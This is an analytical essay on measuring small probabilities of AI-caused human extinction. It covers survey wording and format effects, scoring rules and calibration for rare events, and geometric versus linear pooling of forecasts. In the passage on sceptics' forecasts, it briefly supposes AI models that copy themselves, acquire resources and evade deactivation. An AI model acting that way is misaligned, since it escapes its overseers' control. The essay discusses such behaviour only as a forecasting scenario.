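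AI Impacts' 2022 question asked respondents to divide probability among five outcomes, so an equal split would give the worst outcome a fifth. If the question had listed extinction and permanent human disempowerment separately, making six outcomes, an equal split would have given those two a third in total. The results show no clear sign that the list pulled answers toward an equal split, since the worst outcome had the same median as the direct question about extinction, but rounding could hide a moderate effect.

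Paying people for accuracy may not solve the problem. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) argues that the way a researcher asks for a belief creates a default that carries no information but still influences the respondent's answer. The evidence includes laboratory experiments, sports betting and official inflation expectations, and the effect remains when people have a financial reason to report what they believe. None of these cases involves probabilities as small as those in the XPT.

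### Wording in the surveys of AI researchers

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, a narrower question received a higher median answer than a broader one. One group of researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that this would happen because humans could not control future advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. Logically, the second probability can't be higher than the first, because the second question leaves out cases such as the deliberate use of AI to kill everyone.

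The two questions went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports medians of 5% and 10% for the same two questions in 2023, when far more people answered, which makes it less likely that the gap came from a chance difference between the groups. A plausible explanation is that the narrow question describes a way extinction could happen, while people who read "future AI advances" have to think of one themselves.

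The effect is probably smaller than the doubled median suggests, because a median of round-number answers moves in jumps. The difference in log-odds is 0.75, compared with 13.3 for the change in the public's answer format. The medians also don't show how the wording affected people who gave the lowest estimates. Someone who answers one in a million may have already considered loss of control, in which case mentioning it in the question would add little.

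Researchers' forecasts of AI progress show a stronger effect of wording. The 2023 survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every human occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, one would expect the dates to be close. The survey also asked half the participants how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half in what year the milestone would reach a given probability. Its designers expected this framing to influence the answers, especially on complex questions, so they used both versions.

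The definition of extinction matters as well as the framing. In a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Vasco Grilo points out that the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors requires the death of about 99.99994% of people. He suspects that many forecasters had in mind losses between 99% and 99.99%. With a population of eight billion, a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times the limit.

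Grilo suggests asking about several levels of loss between the XPT's catastrophe (the death of 10% of people) and its extinction threshold, and splitting the extinction question into parts. He guesses that the estimates for extinction would then be much lower. They may well be, but a researcher can get a lower or a higher answer from the same person by choosing how to split the question. If it breaks one path to extinction into successive steps, people multiply several numbers below one, and a single low guess makes the product low. If it breaks extinction into separate causes, people add up the probabilities, and the total tends to rise.

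### "Not at all likely" and 15%

Two surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, show that answers in words correspond only loosely to answers in percentages. In April 2023, the organisation asked American adults to choose words to describe how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 66% of the population thought this "not at all likely". In June, it asked for a percentage chance by 2100 and estimated a population median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would have answered exactly zero.

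The two surveys would be hard to reconcile if they measured the same belief. In one, 66% of adults chose "not at all likely", and in the other, half gave a probability of 15% or more, so at least 16% would have to give both answers. Some people may really speak this way. Karger recalls a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. Asked whether that meant a zero chance of extinction, she said it was maybe 15%. Someone who thinks of 50% as "could go either way" may see 15% as close to the bottom of the scale.

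But the surveys differed in more than their answer scales. The June question covered the period up to 2100, and people thinking of a shorter period have good reason to call extinction less likely. The June poll also showed respondents a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Respondents who have just read that prominent researchers signed such a statement may hesitate to write 0%.

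A real change in opinion over the two months is a less likely explanation. Both surveys asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and the answers barely changed. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. By Rethink Priorities' measure, a random person from the June sample had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random person from the April sample, where 50% would mean no difference.

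Percentages aren't necessarily more accurate than words. A study of Dutch homeowners, *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, asked people to rate the chance of a flood in one of seven categories, because earlier work on flu vaccination had found that such ratings can predict behavior better than percentages. But two people may mean different things by "small", so researchers can't compare their answers directly with an objective probability. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, an experiment with national security professionals, expressing estimates as numbers magnified overconfidence, especially among the least accurate participants.

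Verbal answers are of little use for pooling, though, because someone would have to assign a number to "not at all likely", and the choice between 1% and one in a million would determine the pooled estimate.

### Whether experts would move as much

The natural defence of the expert figures is that people with settled views are harder to influence. Most AI researchers who took part in the XPT had thought about extinction beforehand, and superforecasters routinely convert between percentages and "1 in X". A member of the public who has never considered the question has to make up an answer on the spot and will rely on cues in the wording and answer format.

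The defence has some support. Fox and Clemen found that the pull towards equal shares weakens as people know more about a subject. Between the first private forecasts and the end of the XPT, the median for AI extinction by 2100 moved only from 6% to 3% among the AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters. These changes are small compared with a factor of 600,000. But they show that the medians were stable under argument while the XPT used the standard way of asking throughout. A person can hold firmly to 3% on a percentage form without having considered whether they would also write "1 in 33".

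Other evidence, however, suggests that experts are affected too. The clinicians in Slovic and colleagues' study assessed the risk of violence professionally, and the scale still affected their answers. Fox and Clemen found the bias towards equal shares even among leading specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities. The AI researchers who gave the odd pair of medians were answering questions about their own field.

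I think the effect would probably be smaller in experts, but it could still be large. If the second form lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 1,000, far less than the drop among the public, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The same factor would lower the AI experts' 3% to about 1 in 33,000. Either figure would change how people use these surveys in policy arguments. Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters.

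The institute has been looking for better ways to ask, and Morris describes a plan to borrow a method from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive the strength of sounds, lights and other stimuli. A forecaster would say whether extinction is more or less likely than, for example, being struck by lightning, and a series of such comparisons would narrow the range without the forecaster having to name a number. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on the post, suggests asking first for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then for a more exact figure. He would also show people what their answers imply. Someone who puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could then correct one of the two figures.

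Both methods ask for easier judgments than a blank box does. But a list of ranges that goes down to 1 in 10 million offers more low options than one that stops at 1 in 1,000, and the clinicians' answers suggest that this alone would lower the results. In the comparison method, starting with a coin toss may produce a different answer than starting with lightning. A survey could randomize the starting point and publish the results for each version. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a number in several formats, so the survey could also show respondents their answer as both a percentage and a frequency before they confirm it.

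Until such results exist, anyone who combines estimates from different surveys should first check which answer form each survey used. Suppose half of a panel used the XPT's percentage form and gave the public median of 2%, and the other half used the second form and gave 1 in 30 million. The linear pool would be 1% and the log-odds pool about 1 in 38,000, even though the panel members might all hold the same opinion.

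## What would show that a very small estimate is reliable

When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the form of its question, the median estimate from the same members of the public changed by a factor of 600,000. A very small estimate therefore doesn't prove that the person believes the risk is that small, let alone that they are right. Nobody can check the estimate against outcomes either, because extinction can't happen repeatedly and would leave nobody to do the checking. Any evidence that an estimate of one in ten thousand is reliable has to come from other judgments, by the same person or by people who answer in the same way.

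### Four tests

An answer is stable if the person repeats it a month later, having learned nothing relevant in between.

A set of answers is coherent if no forecaster rates an event as more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, human extinction caused by AI by 2050 can't be more likely than human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which can't be more likely than human extinction from any cause by 2100.

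Discrimination is the ability to give lower probabilities to rarer events. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities and how often the events happen. If someone is calibrated, about one in a thousand of the events they give a 0.1% probability will happen.

A person can pass some of these tests and fail others, as three imaginary forecasters show.

| Way of answering | Stable | Coherent | Discriminates | Calibrated |
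|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "one in a million" about every unlikely event | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Always gives a hundredth of the true chance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives every event in a set the set's average chance, 0.1% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The second forecaster ranks every danger correctly but gets the size of each one wrong. For the third, suppose that half the events have a chance of 0.19% and half have a chance of 0.01%. Answering 0.1% every time is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which events are more dangerous. The first forecaster would fail a stricter coherence test that adds up the parts. If ten separate causes each have a chance of one in a million, the chance that at least one of them operates can't also be one in a million.

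### Results below 1%

The XPT offers indirect evidence on stability, since the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 barely moved during the tournament. But individual forecasts can change without moving the median, and because participants heard arguments throughout, some changes may reflect learning. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger calls the dropout rate a big problem for measuring changes in belief, because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. A cleaner test would ask the same people the question twice and compare their answers in log-odds.

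Coherence is easier to check, because doing so requires no facts about the world. Karger reports that the sceptics in the institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%. They also gave about a 1% chance that an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%.

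These answers are consistent. The warning sign contributes 1% × 1% = 0.01%, a tenth of the total risk. If the sceptics had said that the warning would raise their estimate to 20%, it would have contributed 0.2%, twice their total estimate, so at least one of the three numbers would have been wrong.

The sceptics' 30% chance of a bad outcome from AI in the next 1,000 years is harder to reconcile with 0.1%. Bad outcomes included extinction but also milder disasters, such as one that halves the population and greatly reduces human wellbeing. At a constant yearly risk, 0.1% by 2100 grows to only about 1.3% over 1,000 years. The two answers are compatible if the sceptics expect much greater risk after 2100, or think the milder disasters are far more likely than extinction. Karger emphasises timing. If he's right, the 0.1% depends heavily on the belief that dangerous AI is a long way off, and a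 sceptic who gave up that belief might have to raise the estimate a great deal.

Coherent answers can still be badly wrong. On both forms of the institute's question, the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI was lower than its median for extinction from any cause, as coherence requires. But the two forms gave such different figures that at least one pair of medians must be far from the truth.

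People can, to some extent, tell rare events from rarer ones. In a study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, people estimated how common various causes of death were, and nearly all the true figures were far below 1% of the American population. People tended to give higher estimates for more common causes, but they overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. If the same pattern held for AI, people would overestimate a very small risk of extinction. It may not hold, because people in the study could draw on news reports and the deaths of people they knew.

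Karger says that most of the evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. One reason is that checking calibration far below this range takes an enormous number of forecasts.

### The number of forecasts needed

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 3,000 unrelated events, and is right about every one. On average, three of the events will happen. The chance that none of them happens is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times:

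0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

So even a perfect forecaster has a 5% chance of seeing no events. The next table shows what would happen if the forecaster said 0.1% but the true chance were different.

| True chance of each event | Expected events in 3,000 | Chance of no events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.03% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 30 | Practically zero |

If none of the events happen, the forecaster's estimates were probably not too low. They may well have been ten times too high, but the data can't distinguish that from a hundred times too high. If exactly three events happen, the result looks ideal, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, a fourteenfold range.

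The same check needs 30,000 events for forecasts of one in ten thousand and three million for forecasts of one in a million. Adding more forecasters doesn't reduce these numbers, because if a thousand people forecast whether the same coup will happen, there is still only one outcome to check. The events also have to be unrelated, because a single war or financial crisis can cause many unlikely events at once.

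Researchers also have to wait years to score forecasts about slow-moving risks. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that specialists made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in national borders and in which countries are nuclear powers. Some of those forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

### Why scoring gives little reason for care

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy with a scoring rule that gives people their best expected score when they state what they believe. For very small probabilities, doing so improves their expected score only a tiny amount.

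The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't do anything about the first term on the right. The second, (p − q)², is the cost of the error.

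The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, in units called nats. Lower is again better. The expected cost of saying p when the truth is q is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 0.01%, the error adds (0.0001 − 0.001)² = 0.00000081, or less than one millionth, to the expected Brier score. It adds about 0.0023 − 0.0009 = 0.0014 nats to the expected log loss. The table compares this with other errors.

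| True chance | Stated | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 |

Each time the true probability and the estimate both fall by a factor of ten, the expected Brier penalty for a tenfold error falls by a factor of about a hundred, and the expected log penalty by a factor of about ten. If a tournament paid $10,000 per point of Brier score, someone who said 0.01% when the true probability was 0.1% would lose less than one cent per question on average.

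Those are averages, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 the event doesn't happen, and the forecaster who wrongly said 0.01% scores slightly better than the one who correctly said 0.1%. Over 100 such questions, the forecaster who said 0.01% has a 90% chance of finishing ahead. A tournament that gives prizes to the top few people therefore encourages forecasters to push small probabilities down further.

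The Brier score and the log score differ most when a forecaster answers zero. If the true chance is 0.1%, answering zero instead of 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by one millionth. The log score gives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so analysts usually replace zeros before calculating it.

Karger describes an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-run questions. Those who could earn money for accuracy, or for predicting what superforecasters would say, did better than those who just gave their opinion. But for long-run extinction risk, the XPT report relies mainly on participants' unpaid answers, not on the predictions that could earn money through reciprocal scoring.

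### How much accuracy rounding destroys

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015.

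The method was to round the forecasts and measure how much worse they scored. With seven equal ranges, for example, every forecast from 0% to about 14% becomes 7.1%, the middle of the range. If the extra precision in the original forecasts was false, rounding should not worsen their scores, and it might improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average rise in Brier score, everyone | Average rise, superforecasters |
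|---|---|---|
| 7 ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 ranges | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 ranges | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, whom the project had picked as its top 2% each year, lost the most because their original scores were so good. Their median losses were smaller, at 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. The ability to use finer ranges didn't depend on education or numeracy. It was greater among people randomly assigned to a one-hour training session, so some of it seems teachable.

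Among forecasts from 0% to 14%, rounding to seven ranges worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 85.8% on average and 32.2% at the median. For all forecasters, it worsened the average score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%. Under log scoring, the median improved by 7.5%, which suggests that many ordinary forecasters' extreme answers were too extreme. This gives some support for treating a superforecaster's 1% as more informative than another forecaster's.

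The rounding test doesn't show that a superforecaster's 0.01% differs meaningfully from their 1%, because it replaces both with 7.1%. If the event doesn't happen, rounding worsens the score of the original 1% by 0.0050 and that of the original 0.01% by 0.0051, so the test hardly separates them. On average, a superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 equal ranges, each about nine percentage points wide. This threshold is deliberately conservative, but it falls far short of showing skill at one in ten thousand.

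The log score could in principle separate them better, but zeros are a problem for it. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data, and Friedman and colleagues changed them to 1% and 99% before scoring. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the answers that matter here.

More data of this kind wouldn't help much, because the 888,328 forecasts cover only 380 questions. If each event had a true chance of 0.1%, there would still be a 68% chance that none of them happened. The forecasts also covered only the next 76 days on average, and about an eighth were what Friedman and colleagues call "lay-ups", meaning forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of the deadline. Forecasters have more direct evidence for estimates like these, such as polls when they give a candidate a 1% chance a week before an election.

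### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

If small estimates of extinction risk can't be scored, one might instead trust the people who are most accurate on questions that can be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172 in the XPT. Those 38 covered AI progress, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

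Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, with correlations that were all close to zero and not statistically significant. If the most accurate quarter of participants had been the most worried about AI, or the least, that would have supported one side. Superforecasters and experts also scored about equally well, and the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

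A correlation near zero across 38 questions can't rule out a modest link. The questions were also a weak test of skill at estimating small probabilities, since individual participants failed to beat a simple forecast that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the many low-probability events that didn't occur. Someone who gives such events 0.001% by reflex will do well on them, however well they understand the risk.

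One low forecast failed when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. A single surprise of this kind is not alarming, because about one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen. But the superforecasters had also given only 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on three other benchmarks. If the four events were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000, which is extremely unlikely. However, they were not independent, because the same rapid progress in AI raised the scores on all four.

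These underestimates of AI progress weaken any extinction estimate that is small mainly because its author expected slow progress. But they don't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction is too low, since AI can progress quickly without killing anyone. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, so their forecasts weren't simply biased against change.

### Testing people where the answer is known

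In 2023 the institute announced a plan to find out whether people can judge very small probabilities. Morris describes the familiar problem that people tend to treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their chances once someone asks about them. The institute planned to test forecasters with good records in two ways, paying them well for accuracy.

One test is whether a forecaster's estimates contradict each other. If a forecaster says that event A is ten times as likely as B, and B ten times as likely as C, they should also say that A is a hundred times as likely as C. The comparative judgments the institute hoped to use to elicit estimates can also reveal contradictions. Someone who says AI extinction is less likely than death by lightning (1 in 300,000) but estimates its probability at 0.01% has contradicted themselves, because 0.01% is thirty times as high.

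The other test uses simulated worlds, in which researchers know the true probabilities. They might, for example, run a computer model of an epidemic ten million times, count how often it kills everyone, and ask forecasters to estimate that frequency from the rules and a few sample runs. The computer can produce as many events as the researchers need, which removes the sample-size problem. But a simulation has fixed rules, and much of the disagreement about AI is over what the rules are.

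The results matter for policy as well as for averaging. Morris mentions an argument by some supporters of the precautionary principle, which favours strict limits on technologies whose dangers are uncertain. They argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat an estimate of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%. Stan Pinsent replied in a comment that he suspects people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, since they almost never think about chances as small as 0.000001%.

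In September 2024, Karger said that researchers didn't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and he called the lack of empirical evidence a gaping hole. He didn't know whether careful thought produces better small estimates than an off-the-cuff answer. An experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had found that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others, but it had covered only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would replicate. When the institute published its check of the XPT's short-run questions, it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

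Karger prefers to start with causes of death that have known rates, such as lightning or a falling fridge. He concedes that these are very different from AI extinction, which has no base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). He therefore suggests intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person in 50 years' time. Today's rate is some guide to that, but the forecaster also has to think about how technology will change. If people's accuracy falls sharply as the base rate becomes less relevant, that would be a reason to distrust small estimates of AI extinction, even from people who know the lightning figure.

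### Arguments for a tiny number

Sometimes people have excellent reasons for a very small estimate, whatever their general skill. Anyone can calculate that the chance of matching all six numbers in a lottery with 49 balls is 1 in 13,983,816, even if they have never played. For asteroids, the estimate can be based on the physical record of past impacts. If an object about ten kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, the chance in any one century is about one in a million.

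AI extinction has no known mechanism from which to calculate its probability, as a lottery does, and no historical record, as asteroid impacts do, but its probability can be broken into steps and estimated one step at a time. The respondent who multiplied 10%, 2% and 5% to get 0.01% never had to judge a number below 1%, so the difficulty of imagining a one-in-ten-thousand chance doesn't apply.

Errors multiply along a chain of estimates, so if each of the three numbers is three times too low, the result is 27 times too low. Each step must also be conditional on the earlier ones. The 5% must be the chance of success for an AI that is already able to kill everyone and is trying to, and a person who pictures a typical AI will make it much too small. The four benchmark forecasts show how far off the product can be when several steps share a cause.

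A more general objection comes from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, which discusses safety arguments for particle accelerators. An argument may show that a disaster has a chance of one in a billion, but only if the argument is sound. Its theory, its model of the situation or its calculations may be wrong. Writing X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, they split the probability in two:

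P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Apply this to the chain that gave 0.01%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chain is seriously flawed, perhaps because it leaves out a route to extinction, and that the risk in that case is 2%. Then

P(X) = 0.01% × 0.9 + 2% × 0.1 = 0.209%

The total is about 21 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails. Making the chain more exact would hardly change the total, but checking it for missing routes might.

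The same adjustment changes the asteroid estimate only slightly. If there is a 1% chance that scientists have misread the record, in which case the true rate is ten times higher, the risk rises from 1 to 1.09 in a million. Even a bad misreading has a limited effect, because much more frequent impacts would be hard to reconcile with the Earth's history. Nothing comparable limits the risk from AI if an argument for its safety fails.

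Defenders of very small estimates can answer that the formula depends on a guess about the risk if the argument fails. A guess of 2% produces a large total, but a flaw in an argument against a disaster is not evidence that the disaster is likely. If it were, anyone could inflate a far-fetched danger by pointing out that the case against it might contain a mistake. Correcting errors in the chain might also give a figure lower than 0.01%.

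That answer is fair, but the respondent then has to defend a second small estimate. If they accept a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed and still put the total risk below 0.02%, they must believe that the risk would be below about 0.11% even if their reasoning were flawed, and they can't use the same reasoning to support that.

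## How far small answers move a geometric mean of odds, and whether they should

Whoever runs a survey still has to combine an estimate of one in a million with the other answers, even if nobody can show that it is reliable. In a geometric mean of odds, the estimate's effect depends on how many people answered and on how many factors of ten separate it from the answer the respondent might otherwise have given.

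### The leverage of one answer

The log-odds pool averages n log-odds to get L, and the pooled odds are O = e^L. If one respondent divides their odds by F, their log-odds fall by ln F. The average then falls by (ln F)/n, so

new pooled odds = O / F^(1/n)

The next table shows how much the pooled odds fall when one respondent divides their odds by ten, and how much that respondent would have to lower their odds to halve the pooled odds alone.

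| Respondents | Fall in pooled odds when one person's odds fall tenfold | Factor by which one person must divide their odds to halve the pooled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 4 |
| 10 | 21% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2.3% | About 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | About 10^301 |

A tenfold cut has the same effect wherever it starts, but near zero people can make one without noticing. Because the log-odds curve has a slope of 1/(p(1 − p)), a small error δ in one answer changes the pooled log-odds by about

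δ / (n p(1 − p))

Suppose one of ten respondents gives an answer that is 0.01 percentage points too high. The linear pool rises by 0.001 points in every case. The rise in the pooled odds depends on the answer. (These are exact values, because the formula is accurate only when the error is small compared with p.)

| Intended answer | Answer given | Rise in pooled odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.01% | 0.004% |
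| 10% | 10.01% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.96% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 7.2% |

Since p(1 − p) is the same for 1% and 99%, answers near 100% raise the geometric mean of odds as strongly as answers near 0% lower it. This rarely matters for AI extinction, because low answers are much more common than very high ones.

### A panel of ten

In a hypothetical survey of ten people, nine put the chance of AI extinction at 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.1%, and the tenth answers x. The log-odds of the first nine answers add up to −27.91. If x is 1%, its log-odds are −4.60, so the average of all ten is −32.51/10 = −3.25. That gives odds of 0.0388 and a probability of 3.73%.

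| Tenth answer (x) | Log-odds pool | Linear pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.73% | 8.41% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2.98% | 8.32% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 2.38% | 8.31% | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 1.52% | 8.31% | 5% |
| 1 in 30 million | 1.08% | 8.31% | 5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.77% | 8.31% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 8.31% | 5% |

When x, the answer from one of the ten respondents, falls from 1% to 1 in 30 million (a factor of 300,000), the pooled probability falls by a factor of about 3.4. Under the other two rules, it barely changes. When x is one in a billion, eight of the ten answers are higher than the pooled probability.

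The linear pool is similarly sensitive to high answers. The two highest, 30% and 20%, contribute 5 of its 8.41 percentage points. If the 30% answer had been 60%, the linear pool would rise from 8.41% to 11.41%, while the log-odds pool would rise only from 3.73% to 4.21%. If the other nine respondents had all answered zero, the 30% answer alone would keep the linear pool at 3%. Objecting to a single sceptic's influence on the log-odds pool therefore raises the same question about a single alarmed respondent's influence on the linear pool.

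### When small answers dominate

In a large survey, a single tiny answer above zero has only a small effect on the geometric mean of odds, so it is an exaggeration to say, as people sometimes do, that such an answer "dominates" the result. If the panel is copied ten times to make a hundred respondents, and one of those who said 1% changes to 1 in 30 million, the pooled estimate falls from 3.73% to 3.30%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

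A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero, however large the survey is, because its log-odds are minus infinity. This happens even if the other 999 of a thousand respondents all say 30%. A single answer of 100% likewise makes the pooled estimate 100%. If a survey contains both, the formula divides zero by zero and has no answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that software that prints 50% in this case is following a convention.

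Small answers can also be said to dominate when many people give them for the same reason. If a share s of the respondents divide their odds by F, the pooled odds fall by a factor of F^s, however many respondents there are. Suppose three in ten respondents reacted to a change of answer format as strongly as the public did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the median fell 600,000-fold. The pooled odds would fall by a factor of 600,000^0.3, or about 54, and the panel's 3.73% would become 0.07%. The log-odds pool would give this result whichever three respondents changed their answers. The linear pool would give 8.2% if the three lowest respondents made the same shift and 2.4% if the three highest did.

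A larger sample therefore reduces the effect of one eccentric respondent on the geometric mean of odds, but if the question leads a substantial minority to give tiny probabilities, their answers will still pull the mean down.

### Why a low answer might deserve its influence

Since evidence multiplies a person's odds, someone who starts at 10% and ends at one in ten thousand must have seen evidence that is about 1,100 times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will. To end at one in a million, they would need evidence another hundred times as strong. That stronger evidence has almost no effect on a linear pool, because both answers change the average by nearly the same amount.

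Averaging log-odds also lets opposing evidence cancel. Suppose two people both start at 10%. One learns something that is a hundred times as likely if extinction is coming, and moves to 92%. The other learns something that is a hundred times as likely if it isn't, and moves to 0.11%. Someone who started at 10% and learned both facts would end up back at 10%. Averaging the two answers' log-odds also gives 10%, while averaging their probabilities gives 46%.

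The property statisticians cite most often is external Bayesianity. A pooling rule has this property if updating everyone's probabilities on a shared piece of evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The property assumes that everyone agrees on how strongly the evidence favours one side.

The panel shows the difference when x is 1%. Suppose a warning sign appears, and all ten respondents agree that it is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't.

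| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds pool | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Linear pool | 47.9% | 36.3% |

With the linear pool, the group's probability depends on whether somebody averaged the answers before or after the news, which seems arbitrary.

External Bayesianity is a weaker argument than it first seems, at least for people who disagree because they have different pictures of the world. The ten respondents didn't all expect the warning sign equally. The person at 30% thought it 3.7 times as likely as it would be if extinction were not coming, and the person at 0.1% thought it only 1.01 times as likely. If the sign appears, the first person has made the better prediction and arguably deserves more weight. When the weights change in proportion to the probability each person gave the sign, the linear pool gives 47.9% whether the estimates are pooled before or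 after updating. The ordinary log-odds pool keeps the weights equal, which ignores this evidence about the respondents.

### When a zero should be a veto

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend even the veto, which statisticians usually consider a serious defect. They consider people who start from the same probabilities, each learn something true, update correctly and announce their full results. A good pooling rule should then give the probabilities that one person would hold after learning everything the group knows. They prove that only geometric pooling always does this.

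One of their examples can be told as a detective story. Four suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime. One detective learns that suspect 4 is innocent and assigns a probability of one third to each of the others. A second detective learns that suspects 2 and 3 are innocent and assigns a probability of one half to each of suspects 1 and 4.

| Suspect | First detective | Second detective | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
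|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 42% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 17% | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 17% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 25% | 0 |

Together, the detectives know that suspect 1 did it. The geometric pool gets this right because a zero from any one detective rules a suspect out. The linear pool still gives suspect 4 a 25% chance, although the first detective has proof that suspect 4 is innocent.

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. For AI extinction, that result would be correct if the respondent had learned a fact that ruled extinction out, but people also write 0% for other reasons, and the zeros in surveys rarely meet that condition. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of zero to any of a finite set of possibilities. He called this "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it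 might be wrong.

The theorem also gives less support to averaging small positive answers than its title suggests. It covers people who announce a probability for every possible state of the world, but a survey collects only one number from each person. Suppose suspects 1 and 3 are women, and both detectives answer a survey question about the probability that a woman did it. The first says 2/3 and the second says 1/2. The correct answer is still 100%, but the log-odds pool of those two numbers is 58.6%, close to the linear pool's 58.3%. Geometric pooling was exact when it used the detectives' full lists of probabilities, which the survey didn't collect.

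### Do reported log-odds measure evidence?

The case for letting low answers count assumes that a person's log-odds measure how much evidence they have. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a counterexample in which two experts estimate the chance that a coin will land heads twenty times in a row. The first says 2^−20, or about one in a million, which is the probability for a fair coin. The second says 10%. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, while the first may only be assuming that it is fair. The log-odds pool of their answers is about 1 in 3,000, so the expert who may have no special information has most of the influence.

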